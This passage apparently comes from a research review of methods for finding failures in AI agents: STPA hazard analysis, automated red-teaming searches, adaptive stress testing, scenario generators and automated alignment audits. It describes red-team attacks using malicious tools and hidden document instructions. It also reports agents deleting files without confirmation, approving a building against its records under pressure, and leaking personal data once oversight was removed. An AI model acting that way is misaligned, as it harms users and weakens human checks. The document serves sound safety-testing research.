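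*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of prompts for finding the causes of lost control. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) An analyst goes around the control loop and considers how features of AI could make each part fail. The paper demonstrates the prompts on a national intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chat messages. The framework covers a simple control loop, so it does not yet deal fully with several agents working together or with systems that modify their own training. It also leaves out alignment, or whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. Much of the misbehaviour in the agent experiments may be alignment failures.

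Doshi and colleagues' work comes closest to the disk-space example. Their agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user adds a sensitive medical appointment that overlaps with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's coworkers. Using steps adapted from STPA, the researchers derived a requirement that such emails contain no private information unless the user allows it. They turned this into a rule that software outside the agent could enforce.

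They then modelled the tools and rules in Alloy, a language for checking designs by logic. Without the rules, the checker quickly found a sequence of steps in which private data reached an outside email, but with the rules it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length. This is strong evidence about the rules, assuming the labels marking data as private are correct, but does not show how often a real agent would try to send such an email.

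None of these groups reports running an agent in the contexts it identified, so the hazards are still hypotheses, although they are plausible and some resemble known incidents.

### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) observes that people who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance. One likely reason is the labour involved, which language models could reduce. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy compared with engineers' and researchers' analyses of real systems.

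A model asked for a list of hazards may leave gaps in it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) address this by using ordinary software to control the list's structure. For every control action, their tool creates a slot for each of the four types, and the model must fill each slot with either an unsafe action or an explanation of why none applies. But the model also writes the list of control actions, so the tool creates no slots for any action the model omits.

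The choice of model made a large difference. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of stronger models recovered 26 of the 29 safety principles that Tetteh and colleagues were looking for, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Comparing analyses was also difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models because they had given the same controllers different names. Testers who combine hazard lists from several models will have the same problem.

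In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube breaks, then analyse them with the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method. Xing and Chang, who had helped write that method, reviewed the results. The accidents were technically coherent, with realistic complications such as a dump valve that sticks open. The analysis was much weaker. The model skipped the narrative of events and the breakdown into tasks, used terms from other methods, and drew conclusions about which failures mattered most without calculating anything.

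Claude Opus 4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the researchers gave it no plant-specific information, so a current model with the right documents would probably do better. The pattern is still encouraging for red-teaming, where formal correctness matters less than it does to a nuclear regulator. A tester mainly needs plausible deviations, which the model produced well, and can check them by running the agent.

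A subtler risk is that the model's suggestions will limit which scenarios people think of. Carlucci and colleagues had one language model propose scenarios for each unsafe control action and a separate instance sort them into groups. They warn that this can skew what analysts consider, and they present the results as candidates. The risk seems greatest when the same model drafts the scenarios and runs the agent under test, since it may overlook the same things in both roles.

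### From hazards to red-team tests

A few groups have used hazard analysis to decide what a red team should try. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, did this for the US Defense Department. Their example is a fictional system that helps intelligence analysts by answering questions from retrieved documents. They found that writing a reasonably complete list of hazards from scratch was very difficult even for experts, so they used STPA to produce six general scenarios that each project can adapt. Specialists rate how likely each scenario is and how much it would harm the mission, then choose tests for it.

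Charnetzki and Pomales recommend red-teaming for three of the six scenarios: malicious use, unauthorised use, and unacceptable answers to innocent questions. Only one scenario, a poor answer going unnoticed, was rated high on both scales, and for this they recommend testing with users and measuring answer quality. A team that had started with red-teaming might have missed its most important problem. Charnetzki and Pomales give a plan for testing but no results.

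*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame in which both sides used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. In the game, an AI agent helped one person supervise a swarm of drones guarding a base. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers, who knew little about the system's design, used it to work out what any such system would have to do and how to make it fail.

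The attackers devised 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, intruders create ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real threat. The drone investigates such signals automatically, which is a sensible rule but leads to an unsafe action in this case.

The wargame suggests that structured analysis can give a red team many relevant ideas, including some that defenders using the same method overlook. But the participants judged the attacks without running the system. In one attack, intruders wear patterns designed to hide them from image recognition, and the participants concluded that only a practical test could show whether this would work. The wargame also had no team of attackers working without STPA-Sec, so the result does not show how much the method contributed.

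*SIRAJ* (2025) presents a two-step method that first uses the agent's definition to create seed test cases chosen to cover different harmful outcomes, sources of risk and sequences of actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends that red teams disturb the conditions in which agents work, for example with ambiguous instructions, conflicting goals or deadlines. Both ideas would combine easily with guide words.

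*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a more complete loop. A language model turns safety specifications into scenarios, a simulator runs them, and the results determine whether the model varies a promising scenario or tries something new. The system being tested has to keep a safe distance from obstacles and is not an LLM agent. For the disk-space agent, the two written deviations could be the first scenarios in such a loop.

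To find out whether the structure is worth the extra work, testers need a comparison like the one in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which uses two lists of possible failures. One comes from working systematically through the sequences in which an agent could call its tools, and the other from giving a language model the tool descriptions and asking what could go wrong. The same procedure turns both lists into test cases, so any difference in the failures they reveal should come from how the lists were made. Testers could compare ATHEANA's guide words with a simple request in the same way, using the same agent and the same number of runs for each.

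## How does automated adversarial search find failures?

An automated adversarial search finds failures by trial and error. A program proposes a test, runs it on the target, scores the outcome and uses the score to choose the next test. The search needs only a way to vary the test and a score that shows which variations bring the target closer to failure. It doesn't require anyone to work out beforehand why a context might mislead the target, as nuclear analysts do for a crew before a simulator test.

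For the disk-space agent, one round might go like this:

1. *Propose.* The program chooses a situation, such as a backup report that is two days old.
2. *Run.* The agent does its job on a simulated file server.
3. *Score.* A checker gives 1 if the agent deleted the only good copy of a file, 0.5 if it was about to delete the file but then checked the date, and 0 if it started a new backup first.
4. *Update.* After a score of 0.5 or 1, the program tries variations on the same situation, perhaps adding a failing disk. After a 0, it is more likely to try something else.

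The half mark for near misses in the third step is important because it guides the program's search before it has found a failure. If the agent fails in one situation out of 100,000 and the score only separates failure from success, the program learns almost nothing until it finds a failure by luck.

When the target is a language model, the proposer and the scorer, which researchers call the judge, are usually language models too. Many of these searches vary the user's request, but some vary only the surrounding context. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) describes a search that adds distracting material to a question without changing the question or its answer. On four benchmarks, this lowered the performance of mainstream models by more than 45% on average. The models were answering questions, not using tools, but the result shows that a search over context alone can greatly reduce a model's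 performance.

### Keeping the failures varied

The simplest objective is to cause as many failures as possible. A developer can train one language model to write tests and reward it whenever the target responds badly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) measures such a model by the percentage of its tests that get a toxic response. A response counts as toxic if its toxicity score from a classifier exceeds a chosen threshold.

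A model trained only on this objective can keep collecting rewards by rephrasing one successful test, so the training gives it no incentive to find other kinds of failure. The "curiosity" in the title is an extra reward for tests unlike the earlier ones, which addresses this problem.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to find a variety of failures. The program keeps its tests in a grid, where each cell stands for a combination of features, such as one category of risk and one style of request. In each round, it takes a test from the grid and has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell. If the judge rates the new test above the one already in that cell, the new test replaces it. Because each cell holds only one test, the program can't fill the grid with versions of the same failure and has to find different ones.

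Someone still has to choose the features, and the search is limited to the cells those features define. For an agent, the rows could be the guide words and the columns the unsafe actions. One cell would hold the worst case found so far in which something happens "late" and the agent deletes the wrong file.

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in six categories that included inappropriate tool use and data leaks. The program had to keep its tests different from one another and cover most of the categories. The researchers then removed one requirement at a time and measured what happened.

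| Version of the search | Failures found | Categories covered | New attack patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version, up to 1,000 tests | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No requirement for different tests | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No requirement to cover categories | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
| Full version, up to 2,000 tests | 49 | 6 of 6 | 12 |

Without the coverage requirement, the program found almost as many failures, but all were in two categories, which the total alone would not show. Doubling the number of tests added just two failures. That could mean few were left, or that the search had run out of ways to find more.

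### Dividing a budget among risks

A search can also treat variety as a budgeting problem. *ProbeLLM*, for example, divides its tests between looking for new regions of failure and exploring the ones it has found. A more recent system, from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, learns during the search which categories of risk deserve more tests. (CART stands for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming.) It starts by testing each of 12 categories, then chooses among them by a method called Thompson sampling. For a category with $n$ tests so far and $f$ failures, the program draws a random number:

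$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1)$$

This distribution describes the failure rates that are plausible given the results so far, and it narrows as the program runs more tests. The program then tests the category with the highest draw. For a category with 8 failures in 10 tests, the draw will average 0.75. For an untested category, the draw is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so it would beat the first category's draw one time in four. The program therefore runs most of its tests in categories where it has found failures, but keeps returning to those it has rarely tested.

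In one run of 99 tests, the initial scan of the 12 categories found no failures. The first failure came in the 13th test, and the program used 58 of the 87 tests after the scan on the two weakest categories.

Zhang and colleagues tried CART on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each run had 1,000 tests for chat and 3,200 for agents, which had simulated tools for files, email, databases and other systems. One language model wrote the tests, often by adapting cases from existing benchmarks, and another judged the results. For comparison, the researchers also ran the original cases unchanged.

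CART found a higher rate of failure than replay for every model with a baseline. On a collection of standard harm benchmarks, the rate for GLM-5.2 was about 15 percentage points higher with CART. The gap was largest for agents, where replay found almost no failures and CART found a substantial number for every model. A model's ranking in chat did not reliably predict its ranking as an agent, so developers of agents cannot rely on chat results.

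The higher rate comes partly from the search method. Suppose a model fails half the tests in one category and 2% of those in another. A tester who splits 1,000 tests equally between them will see a 26% failure rate. A program that learns to put 900 of the tests into the weaker category will find a 45% failure rate, although the model is the same. In the agent runs, most tests and most failures involved malicious tools added to the agent's set. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their rates describe what the search found, not how often failures occur in real use.

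### Exploiting the judge

A search maximises the judge's score, which can be high even when the agent has not failed. If the judge tends to label a certain harmless response as harmful, tests that produce this response will score well, and the program will make more of them. As the program searches harder, more of the "failures" it finds may be the judge's mistakes.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples of these mistakes from earlier work. Two judges often misclassified a distinctive safe response by Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another judge flagged responses that contained no words. Attacks that use strings of nonsense may also cause the target to give rambling answers that judges wrongly count as successes.

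Zhang and colleagues found that the measured failure rate can depend heavily on which model is the judge. They kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried every pairing of seven models as test-writer and judge. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the failure rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Each judge's verdicts also determined which tests came next, so the two runs used different tests, and the nearly threefold difference in their failure rates can't be attributed to the judges' strictness alone. When all seven judges scored the same replayed cases, their failure rates ranged only from 0% to 5.5%. Across all 49 pairings, the choice of test-writer accounted for about 74% of the variation, the choice of judge for about 6%, and the combination of the two for the rest.

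The researchers also had six models review 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi had played all three roles. The reviewers agreed with 98.9% of them. This suggests that Kimi is a reliable judge, but it doesn't explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, because the review didn't include their verdicts from the GPT-5.5 runs. The reviewers were also all language models, so they could share the same blind spots.

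By the end of the GPT-5.5 runs, after 285 tests each, every failure rate had almost stopped changing, but the rates differed widely from one another. A stable rate can therefore still be wrong, and more tests would not have resolved the differences.

A tester can often check what an agent did instead of asking a judge to interpret what it wrote. For the disk-space agent, a short program can check whether a good copy of each file still exists on the simulated server. CART similarly uses fixed rules to flag dangerous tool calls, and planted markers to detect whether an agent followed instructions hidden in a document. Such checks can have bugs, but their results don't depend on how persuasive the transcript is.

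### Searching for the most likely failure

Even with a correct judge, a search may find real failures in situations that never arise in use. An adversary that controls everything around the agent can nearly always make it fail somehow, much as an oncoming driver can cause a crash by swerving at the last moment, no matter how good the other car is.

Adaptive stress testing deals with this by looking for the most *probable* path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method and its use on aircraft. It requires a simulator, a definition of failure, and a model of how likely each disturbance is. A disturbance is anything in the surroundings that varies by chance, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. At each step $t$, the simulator is in state $s_t$ and the search chooses a disturbance $x_t$. The aim is to find the sequence that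 solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states and $T$ is the last step. In words, the search looks for the failure that requires the least unusual run of events.

The program learns to do this from rewards:

- If the run ends in failure, it receives a large bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the "miss distance", which measures how far the run was from failure.
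- At every step before the end, it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare disturbance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward reflects the probability of the whole path. Because the bonus is so large, the program first learns to cause a failure and then looks for more likely ways to cause it.

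Suppose an agent fails either when three independent conditions coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or when a single rare event occurs, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. An ordinary search might report either failure. Adaptive stress testing ranks the combination higher because it is more likely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. ATHEANA's analysts similarly screen out deviations that are too unlikely to matter.

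### What the method found in aircraft

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The probabilities came from a statistical model of American air traffic, based on radar data. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

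Because the system was closed software, the researchers could not see or save its internal state. Instead, they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising situation by replaying them. The same method might help with an agent whose developer does not reveal its workings, if the tester can make the agent's runs repeatable.

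The researchers ran 100 searches with two aircraft and 100 with three, using different starting positions. They found near collisions in 18 of the two-aircraft searches and 25 of the three-aircraft searches. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random sampling found none in the same computing time as the search.

Few of the near collisions had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to a first instruction. By the time the pilot began to climb as instructed, that pilot's aircraft was below the other and climbing towards it. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover. This combination is very close to an error-forcing context, although the "operator" that erred was software.

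In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system told every aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The search found this problem independently of the ACAS X developers, who already knew about it. One such case is modest evidence for the search, but the studies of ATHEANA provided no such evidence for its search.

The researchers also used the method to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. They ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search when a near collision happened with one system but not the other. Searching from 2,700 starting positions for each kind of failure, they found 28 paths on which only the newer system failed and 39 on which only the older one did. Agent developers could run the same comparison when they replace a model.

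### What a likely path does not show

The 18% in the two-aircraft searches overstates the probability of a near collision, because the search was designed to find near collisions and started from positions where they were likely. In a test of a later version on almost six million simulated encounters, the probability was about 1 in 5,700.

The most probable path can also account for only a small part of the total risk. ATHEANA's formula adds up the contributions of all the contexts, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the single largest one. If a thousand different paths to failure each have a probability of one in a million, and another path has a probability of one in 10,000, the thousand paths together carry ten times the risk of the single path, but the search would report the single path.

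The result also depends on the model of disturbances. Some near collisions happened because one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues thought these were even rarer in reality than their model implied, because pilots receive an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out. They could recognise the mistake because they knew how pilots behave, but a tester may not know how people will use a new AI agent nearly as well.

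Engineers have since applied the method to other vehicles and systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a search using deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns which disturbances to choose, found failures more efficiently than the tree search used for aircraft, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a curved flight path that continued about three nautical miles past where it should have ended.

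### Stress-testing language models

Applying the method to a language model requires a way to estimate how probable a piece of text is. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the target model itself for this. They trained a second model to continue ordinary Reddit conversations in ways that led the target to produce unsafe text. The reward combined a safety filter's score with the probability the target assigned to the second model's text.

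Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacks succeeded 5.1 times as often as those of earlier methods and were 2.1 times as likely under the target model. When the researchers trained the attacker on unsafe output alone, its text became less natural, so training has to target likely failures explicitly.

But what a model would write is only a proxy for what its users will write. A fluent sentence can describe a situation that never occurs. The target models were also small text-completion models with no tools or safety training.

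*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied search to a setting closer to that of AI agents, in which three small language models drove a simulated car on a motorway. The search froze the simulation at a chosen moment and varied the model's input. It could withhold the cars' positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes, add noise to the readings, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples, or ask for cautious or aggressive driving. There were 240 combinations of these changes for each moment. The search sampled five decisions for each one and looked for combinations that made the model's decisions inconsistent or led to a crash.

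When the program searched all the combinations, Llama 3.2 3B gave three or more different decisions in about 60% of them, compared with 24% for Qwen 3 8B.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that when they searched only a quarter of the combinations, an average of about 45% of those searched produced three or more different decisions, almost the same share as in the full search. A random quarter should also contain about 45%, so the guided search did no better than chance on this measure, although they take the result as a sign of efficiency. The guided search may still help to find the rarer combinations that cause crashes.

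More importantly, this version leaves out the focus on likely failures that made adaptive stress testing attractive. The reward treats the loss of any sensor the same, whether that sensor fails every week or once in ten years. Chakraborty and colleagues note that users could add a penalty for rare failures.

The disk-space agent would be a reasonable candidate for the full method if its logs could supply the probabilities. Miss distance is easy to measure between two aircraft, but it is less obvious how to measure how close an agent came to deleting the wrong file. That could depend on whether the agent opened the report, noticed the date, or wrote the delete command without running it.

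### People and programs

Wei and colleagues also compared their program with three human experts. Each method had the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' program | 47 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 |
| Standard attack templates | 18 |
| Three human experts | 12 |
| Random prompts | 5 |

The program found nearly four times as many failures as the experts, and more in every category. Its advantage per hour was probably even greater, since it could run about 120 tests a minute.

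The comparison provides limited evidence because it covers only one fairly small model and three people. The totals also don't show whether the 12 failures the experts found were among the 47 the program found. If they were not, a developer would want to use both methods. The totals also depend on what counts as a failure. Wei and colleagues describe a case of "data exfiltration" in which the model invented realistic personal details, which is undesirable but much less serious than leaking real ones.

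People also decide what the program should look for. In this study, they chose the six categories, selected the starting examples and checked the results. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a study of red-teaming on 100 AI products, which concluded that automation widens coverage but human oversight remains indispensable. When testing an agent, people may contribute most by noticing that a harmless-looking condition, such as a password that expires on Sundays, belongs in the search.

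### When attack success rates can be compared

Researchers usually summarise a red-teaming method by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the intended failure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. A comparison is meaningful only if the rates refer to quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

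One comparison that breaks the first condition gave a new attack a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers behind it had drawn 392 responses to each request for the new attack, picked the worst, and counted a success if that one was harmful. For the older attack, they had drawn a single response. If each response has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in $K$ attempts is

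$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts therefore looks almost infallible.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, without using any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, but much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

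The appropriate rate depends on how the agent is used. For an agent that does a job once, the owner needs the failure rate per run, which ATHEANA's formula also requires. If the same agent works on 400 servers every night, or an attacker can keep trying, the chance of at least one failure matters more. Because the two rates measure different things, a tester must not compare one with the other.

The second condition can fail because of the tests. The same earlier study used ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high "success" rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

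It can also fail because of the judge, even when the judge is equally accurate for both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about each one 80% of the time. The table includes the error rates that their figures imply.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
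| Safe responses that the judge counts as failures | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B appears considerably less safe, but the whole difference comes from the kinds of mistake the judge makes.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers:

1. define what they are measuring, including the goals an attacker might have, the attacker's resources and what counts as success;
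2. compare only rates that count success in the same way;
3. check that complying with each test request would really be harmful;
4. report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack, and correct the rates statistically where it differs.

They do not object to red-teaming that only aims to show a failure is possible. One genuine example is enough for that, however the tester found it.

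A tester who wants a failure rate from an automated search needs to rerun the contexts it finds, because the search selects the runs that went wrong. Suppose a program tries 1,000 contexts once each, and the agent has a 1% chance of failing in each. About ten runs will fail, and the program will record a 100% failure rate for those ten contexts. Only fresh runs in the same contexts, not used to guide the search, would show that the rate is 1% and that those ten are no more likely to cause a failure than the others.

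## What does automated scenario generation add?

Automated scenario generation gives a tester a broad set of situations that were not chosen for having made the agent fail. Unlike a search, a generator starts from a written specification, such as a list of risks, and turns each item into situations in which the agent can act. It need not use the agent's failures to decide what to generate next.

For the disk-space agent, the specification might list four ways the evidence of a backup can mislead, three kinds of pressure and two levels of oversight, which makes 24 combinations. A language model would write out each one, including the engineer's message, the files on the server, the backup report and each tool's replies. The tester would run all 24, even if the first five had already revealed failures.

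Different agents can be tested in the same generated situations, which makes their failure rates easier to compare than failure rates from a search. But a generator can't go far beyond its specification. If nobody lists a failing disk, the situations are unlikely to include one, however many the model writes. The guide words would be one way to draw up a better list.

### From 16 risks to 1,072 scenarios

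Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, used this approach to test 12 models. They sorted the ways an agent can fail into five dimensions:

- *Interaction understanding:* the agent misreads the request or gives in to pressure.
- *Goals and norms:* it pursues the wrong goal, drifts from the right one or ignores side effects.
- *Robustness:* misleading information, outside inducements or a long series of steps make it unreliable.
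- *Supervision:* it responds badly when people monitor, interrupt, correct or audit it.
- *Autonomy:* it exceeds its authority or takes dangerous actions.

The researchers divided these into 16 subcategories and wrote a specification for each, describing how the failure comes about, what the agent may do, a safe and a risky course of action, the tools, the pressure a user would apply, and the criteria for judging the result. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios per subcategory as seeds, and GPT-5.4 used the seeds and the specification to write 100 more. Claude Opus 4.7 scored these candidates. The researchers used the scores and a set of fixed rules to drop flawed candidates and limit the number of similar ones, keeping 60. With the seven seeds, that made 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in total.

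In each run, GPT-5.4 played a user who put pressure on the agent for up to four turns, while software simulated the tools. GPT-5.4 then judged the whole run as safe or unsafe. The agent's replies affected the user's next message but not the choice of scenarios.

One scenario resembles the disk-space example. A user whose workspace is almost full asks an assistant which old files could be deleted. The assistant may recommend deletions but must not delete anything without explicit confirmation. After Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the files, the user told it to remove the largest, longest-unused batch without confirming each item. Gemini deleted the batch, and GPT-5.4 judged the run unsafe.

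Some people would take the user's second message as permission. Borderline cases like this may help explain why two students who independently labelled the same 160 runs agreed on only 80% of them. GPT-5.4 gave the same label as the students in 85% of the runs they agreed on.

Each model was tested on each scenario twice, once with instructions saying the agent was trusted to work independently and once with a warning about exceeding its authority. On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The table shows the models whose position the researchers describe, with results averaged across four judges.

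| Model | Share of runs judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below 10% |
| GLM-5.1 | Below 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Around 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Above 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 80% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large for errors in judging to explain, though small differences in the middle mean little. In a subset of 2,688 runs, models with fewer unsafe runs tended to make more progress on their tasks, so the safest models weren't simply refusing to work. All 12 models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

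Misleading context had the highest rate of any subcategory, at 77.9%. In one such scenario, a summary lists every inspection of a building as passed, but the source records list the fire-safety inspection as pending. The agent saw the correct status in the records but still approved the building under pressure from the user. Jia and colleagues traced the causes of 170 unsafe runs and attributed only 29 to misreading the context, compared with 48 to poor reasoning about authority and 40 to giving in to pressure.

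The four-turn limit probably hid some failures. On a sample of 180 scenarios, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4% when the researchers allowed ten turns. It rose from 62.9% to 80% for failures that build up over many steps.

The 47.1% average also gives the 16 subcategories equal weight, because each has 67 scenarios. An agent in use is unlikely to encounter them equally often.

### Changing one condition at a time

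Two scenarios on such a list usually differ in so many ways that a tester can't tell which difference mattered. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by editing existing records of agents at work. It takes 157 records from an earlier dataset in which the danger arose without an attacker, cuts each one at a critical point, changes one feature of the context, and has a model write the agent's next thought and action.

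In one record, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight while a video editor is running. In the edited version, the computer is running an intensive-care monitor, so the same command might endanger a patient rather than lose somebody's work.

The researchers varied six features: how harmful the action's direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. A panel of language models checked that each edit had changed only the intended feature.

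Such pairs isolate the effect of context because the request, the agent's role and its tools stay the same. If results differ consistently across many pairs, the edit is the likely cause. The Halden comparison of the leaking relief valve worked the same way, since only the indicator differed between the two groups of crews.

Shang and colleagues also built pairs that differ in whether the agent can do what the user wants safely. Let $F$ be the set of actions that carry out the request and $S$ the set that avoid the danger:

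$$\text{safe path: } F \cap S \neq \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{no safe path: } F \cap S = \varnothing$$

The disk-space agent can complete its task safely if a large folder is properly backed up. If every large folder holds the only copy of something, the agent has to refuse, ask or propose another solution. The full test has 1,249 items, and the researchers ran 20 models on it. The table shows how often two groups of these models acted unsafely.

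| Models | Safe path | No safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models in the study | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general-purpose open models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

An agent that ignored its surroundings and always did as it was told could do well in the first column but would fail every time in the second. The pairs therefore partly measure whether an agent changes its behaviour when the context changes, so the difference between the columns doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reckless when no safe path exists.

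Removing oversight had a particularly large effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 45 (52%) became unsafe when the edit removed any check before the action took effect. When the edit increased the number of people or things affected, 14 of 78 cases (18%) became unsafe. Some cases would have changed on a simple rerun, but since only 18% changed with the second edit, chance probably explains only a minority of the changes after oversight was removed.

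In some of these cases, the model may have taken the same action both times, but only the original had a confirmation prompt to catch the mistake. In others, its behaviour clearly changed. For example, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it when the user had approved this in advance and then become unavailable.

The method changes one feature at a time, so it would miss an error-forcing context that combines two, like the icy roof and the methodical crew, unless the original record already contained one of them. It also tests only the agent's next step, so it can't show whether an agent that starts badly would recover.

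### Petri and Bloom

Other tools let a language model invent the agent's surroundings as the test proceeds. Anthropic released one of these, Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), in October 2025. A Petri audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation or behaviour to explore.
2. A model called the auditor turns this into a scenario, writes the target's instructions, and plays the user and the tools.
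3. The target model responds, often over many turns.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for several kinds of misbehaviour.

Petri is partly a search, because its auditor adapts to the target's replies and can return to an earlier point to try something else. It is meant to find unexpected behaviour.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that a researcher has already identified. In the first stage, a model works out what the behaviour would look like, and the second stage generates scenarios that might bring it out. A model then plays the user and tools in each scenario, without going back to retry. A judge scores each run from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of runs that score at least 7.

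To validate Bloom, the researchers instructed models to have ten quirks and compared them with ordinary copies. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. The best judge model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on 40 transcripts.

But the results depended on which model simulated the user and the tools. For one quirk, the difference between the quirky and ordinary models was about one point with GPT-5 and about six with other models. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise users to report Bloom results together with the settings used.

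Anthropic has since released two more versions of Petri. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the first of these, which added 70 seed instructions for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per target. It warns that the absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could bring out each behaviour. It calls this mix largely arbitrary, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

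Petri's third version incorporates Bloom and lets users change the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls a test that others rely on.

### Automated audits in system cards

Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company's system cards, which describe its tests of new models, report results from a larger audit that works similarly. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, the audit of Claude Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. The judge scored about 30 aspects of behaviour.

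That is an average of two sessions per scenario. The auditor can restart a conversation many times within a session, so a session's score does not measure how likely the model is to fail in a single run.

Later cards use the audit to compare models. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this measure, then reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Such comparisons depend on the scenarios. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

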